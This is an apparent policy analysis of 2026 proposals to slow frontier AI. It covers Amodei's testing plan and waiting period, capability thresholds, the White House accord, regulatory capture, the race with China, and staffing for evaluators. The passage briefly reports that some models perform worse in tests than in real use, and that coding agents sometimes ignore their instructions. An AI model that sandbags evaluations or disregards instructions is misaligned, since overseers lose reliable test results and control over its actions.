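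De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants public thresholds and fixed timelines. Export rules on encryption used to work this way, with the government publishing the key lengths that triggered a review but keeping its assessment methods secret. The White House's voluntary framework has no published threshold, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

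### Amodei's testing plan and waiting period

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the United States regulates aircraft. Every model above a threshold of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. A government agency, or private testers licensed and inspected by the government, would run the tests. The government could block any model whose results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies against political favouritism. These limits soon became relevant, as the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 that same month.

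Amodei added to this plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a link between the pace of development and the quality of safeguards. The risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

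The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company finished a much more capable model. During that time, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, as it is in the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants it to give people time to study a model before anyone uses it to build the next one. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

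Ninety days would suit an evaluator better than most earlier halts. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, for example, took eleven weeks and would fit within that time. Fourteen days is enough to attack a model's safeguards but too short for such a study. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

The wait also delays a company by less than its full length, because staff can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the wait lasts W days and research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During the wait, the company does work that would have taken W/r days with the new model, so it loses W(1 − 1/r) days. The wait also limits how often a company can replace one model with the next. Even if building a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four replacements a year.

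| Length of wait | Most handovers in a year | Days lost per model if research goes 1.25 times as fast | Days lost per model if it goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 | 45 |

The wait therefore delays the most progress when a new model would greatly speed up research, which is also when officials have most reason to examine the model. That is a good feature in a safety rule. But the wait limits only the number of steps, not their size, and a very capable model could take an enormous step in the days after the wait ended.

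If the law required a wait only after a large jump in ability, a company could avoid it by releasing its progress in small steps. A rule that compared each model with the last one to complete a full wait would close this gap. If a company sold the model during the wait, a rival could use it for the same kind of research, and officials would have to watch the rival too.

### Thresholds, a letter and an accord

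Amodei's fifth principle would let officials stop a model because of what it can do, regardless of any waiting period. According to InfoCom, they could block training or use once the model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also proposed capability thresholds. Under such rules, as in the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a test result would trigger a halt. The authority would use the halt to check whether the safeguards had caught up, and the developer could end it by improving them.

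A threshold depends on the accuracy of the test behind it. If a model performs worse in tests than in real use, as some have, it could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. A fixed wait doesn't depend on the test, so the two would work better together. The law would hold every frontier model for a set time, and hold any that crossed a threshold until the company had dealt with the problem.

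Signatories of the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter wanted a slowdown but largely left open how to achieve it. Dean Ball, one of them, says in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Another commenter quoted there supports a speed limit but has no idea how to impose or measure one, and until someone works that out, an agency would have little to enforce.

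The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more definite but has no legal force. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Officials and the companies met in December to agree on deadlines for it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord, but he argues that the public could be in danger if even one company breaks a voluntary promise.

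| Measure | What would have to wait | Who would test | What the authority would do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Release outside the federal programme | The Department of Energy, with outside assessors | Test models and recommend permanent rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development | Whoever the later rules appoint | Write comprehensive federal rules |
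| Amodei's testing plan | Release of a model | A government agency or licensed private testers | Decide whether to block it |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | Evaluators inside and outside the company | Study the model and decide whether to extend the wait |
| White House accord | Nothing | Auditors hired by the companies | Follow up the companies' promises |

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

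David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests, for example by imposing rules that only large companies can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about the November essay. Freedom Bunker quotes his objection that Amodei thinks hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

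The accusation of keeping out small competitors fits compulsory testing better than it fits the waiting period, which restricts whoever has the most capable model and gives everyone else time to catch up. A large company can more easily pay for tests and lawyers, and it already knows the officials who would write the standards. A high threshold of computing power would exempt most start-ups, but one that grew past it would face the full cost at once.

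Rasser replies that the United States already has a form of capture. In the Fable 5 case, officials seem to have acted on one company's report about another company's product, with no standard way to check the report. An agency with public procedures is unlikely to be more exposed to private influence.

More worryingly, Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October, according to Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, cited by Common Dreams. That bill would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. This limit would rule out a pause to gather information, because officials would have to prove the danger before they could halt a model to investigate it. Amodei says he opposes broad limits on state laws and will make his five principles a priority. Congress can test that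 commitment by introducing a bill that contains the principles and asking Anthropic to support it.

A statute would also avoid the competition-law problem with voluntary joint halts, which Mark Zuckerberg has compared to a cartel, because companies that each obey the same waiting period have made no agreement. They would still need to be careful if they met to negotiate the rule's details or exchanged plans while it applied.

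### China and the race

Trump's main answer to calls for slower development is that "whoever wins AI, wins". He fears that strict rules would let China catch up, and an American waiting period would not apply to laboratories there.

Amodei thinks the United States has room for some delay. He says its leading developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but Congress could protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. Freedom Bunker counters with a ranking that puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A single ranking is weak evidence, but if the lead is that small, there is much less room for delay.

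The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time a waiting period would lose. Suppose an American company finishes four frontier models a year, waits 90 days with each, and would otherwise do research 1.25 times as fast with each new one. It would lose 18 days per model, or 72 days a year. A six-month lead would last about two and a half years if Chinese developers kept their present pace. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 180 days a year and the lead would be gone in about twelve months. A short waiting period is therefore sustainable for now, but a permanent one would eventually need Chinese cooperation or much stronger export controls.

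The calculation leaves out theft and copying. If China can steal an American model's weights, faster American research helps both countries, and a waiting period that leads a company to protect its weights could preserve more of the American lead than the delay loses. Chinese developers also make many of their models free to download, which limits what any law can do after release. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models, even American ones.

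The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the EU's requests show that a government can question Chinese developers that sell in its market. The European Commission has also revived its push for a global agreement, although its president, von der Leyen, expects this to take time. These steps do not yet create a shared waiting period. To check that the other was observing one, each side would need some access to the other's data centres.

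### Checking the wait, and finding people to do it

Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to the written instructions that programmers give coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore. The exemption for safety work is the weakest point, because the company decides for itself which research is about safety and which makes models more capable, and plenty of research does both.

A legally required waiting period would be easier to check than a voluntary one if the law required records. A company that runs its models on its own computers can log which model each research job uses, and an inspector could compare the log with a sample of the work. The company could falsify the log, but many employees would have to keep quiet, and whistleblower protection would make falsification riskier. Classifying the research would still be hard, even with embedded evaluators to judge disputed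 projects.

Governments are short of people who can test AI models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Licensed private testers could add staff quickly, which is one attraction of Amodei's plan, but they would recruit from the same small group of experts and might hesitate to fail a company that hires them. A licensing agency could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning testers to companies and setting the testers' fees.

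A 90-day waiting period would give an agency more time to review a model, but an agency with only three people who understand frontier training could still be overloaded if three companies finished models in the same month. Congress would need to provide enough staff before the waiting period took effect. Otherwise, officials would have to choose between extending every wait and letting models proceed without adequate review.

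### Too weak to matter?

Some safety researchers think the proposals would slow AI too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The handover figures partly support him, since four to six generations a year, each building the next, would still be very fast. The plan also sets no limit on how much better each generation could be than the last.

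Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators would approve some dangerous ones, and companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against a rule that ends the wait automatically once a model passes its tests. It is weaker against a rule that lets officials extend the wait when the tests are inconclusive, though an agency that extended it every time would impose an indefinite pause.

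thezvi supports testing and audits but doubts that they would have teeth, since the leading laboratories already test their models before release. He also questions Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause, which are AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and a belief that companies can build it safely. If the second reason is the main one, Amodei ought to favour a pause that included China. thezvi wants him to say whether he does.

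### What could pass

The November 2026 elections made an AI law more likely, but not certain. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

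Wiblin thinks some measures could attract that many. He sees signs of broad support for protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress and perhaps giving officials kill switches. He also suggests requiring developers to secure their model weights against theft before they train more powerful models. This would pause training until a clear condition was met. Officials would have to inspect each company's security to decide whether it had met the condition, which would give the company a reason to let them in.
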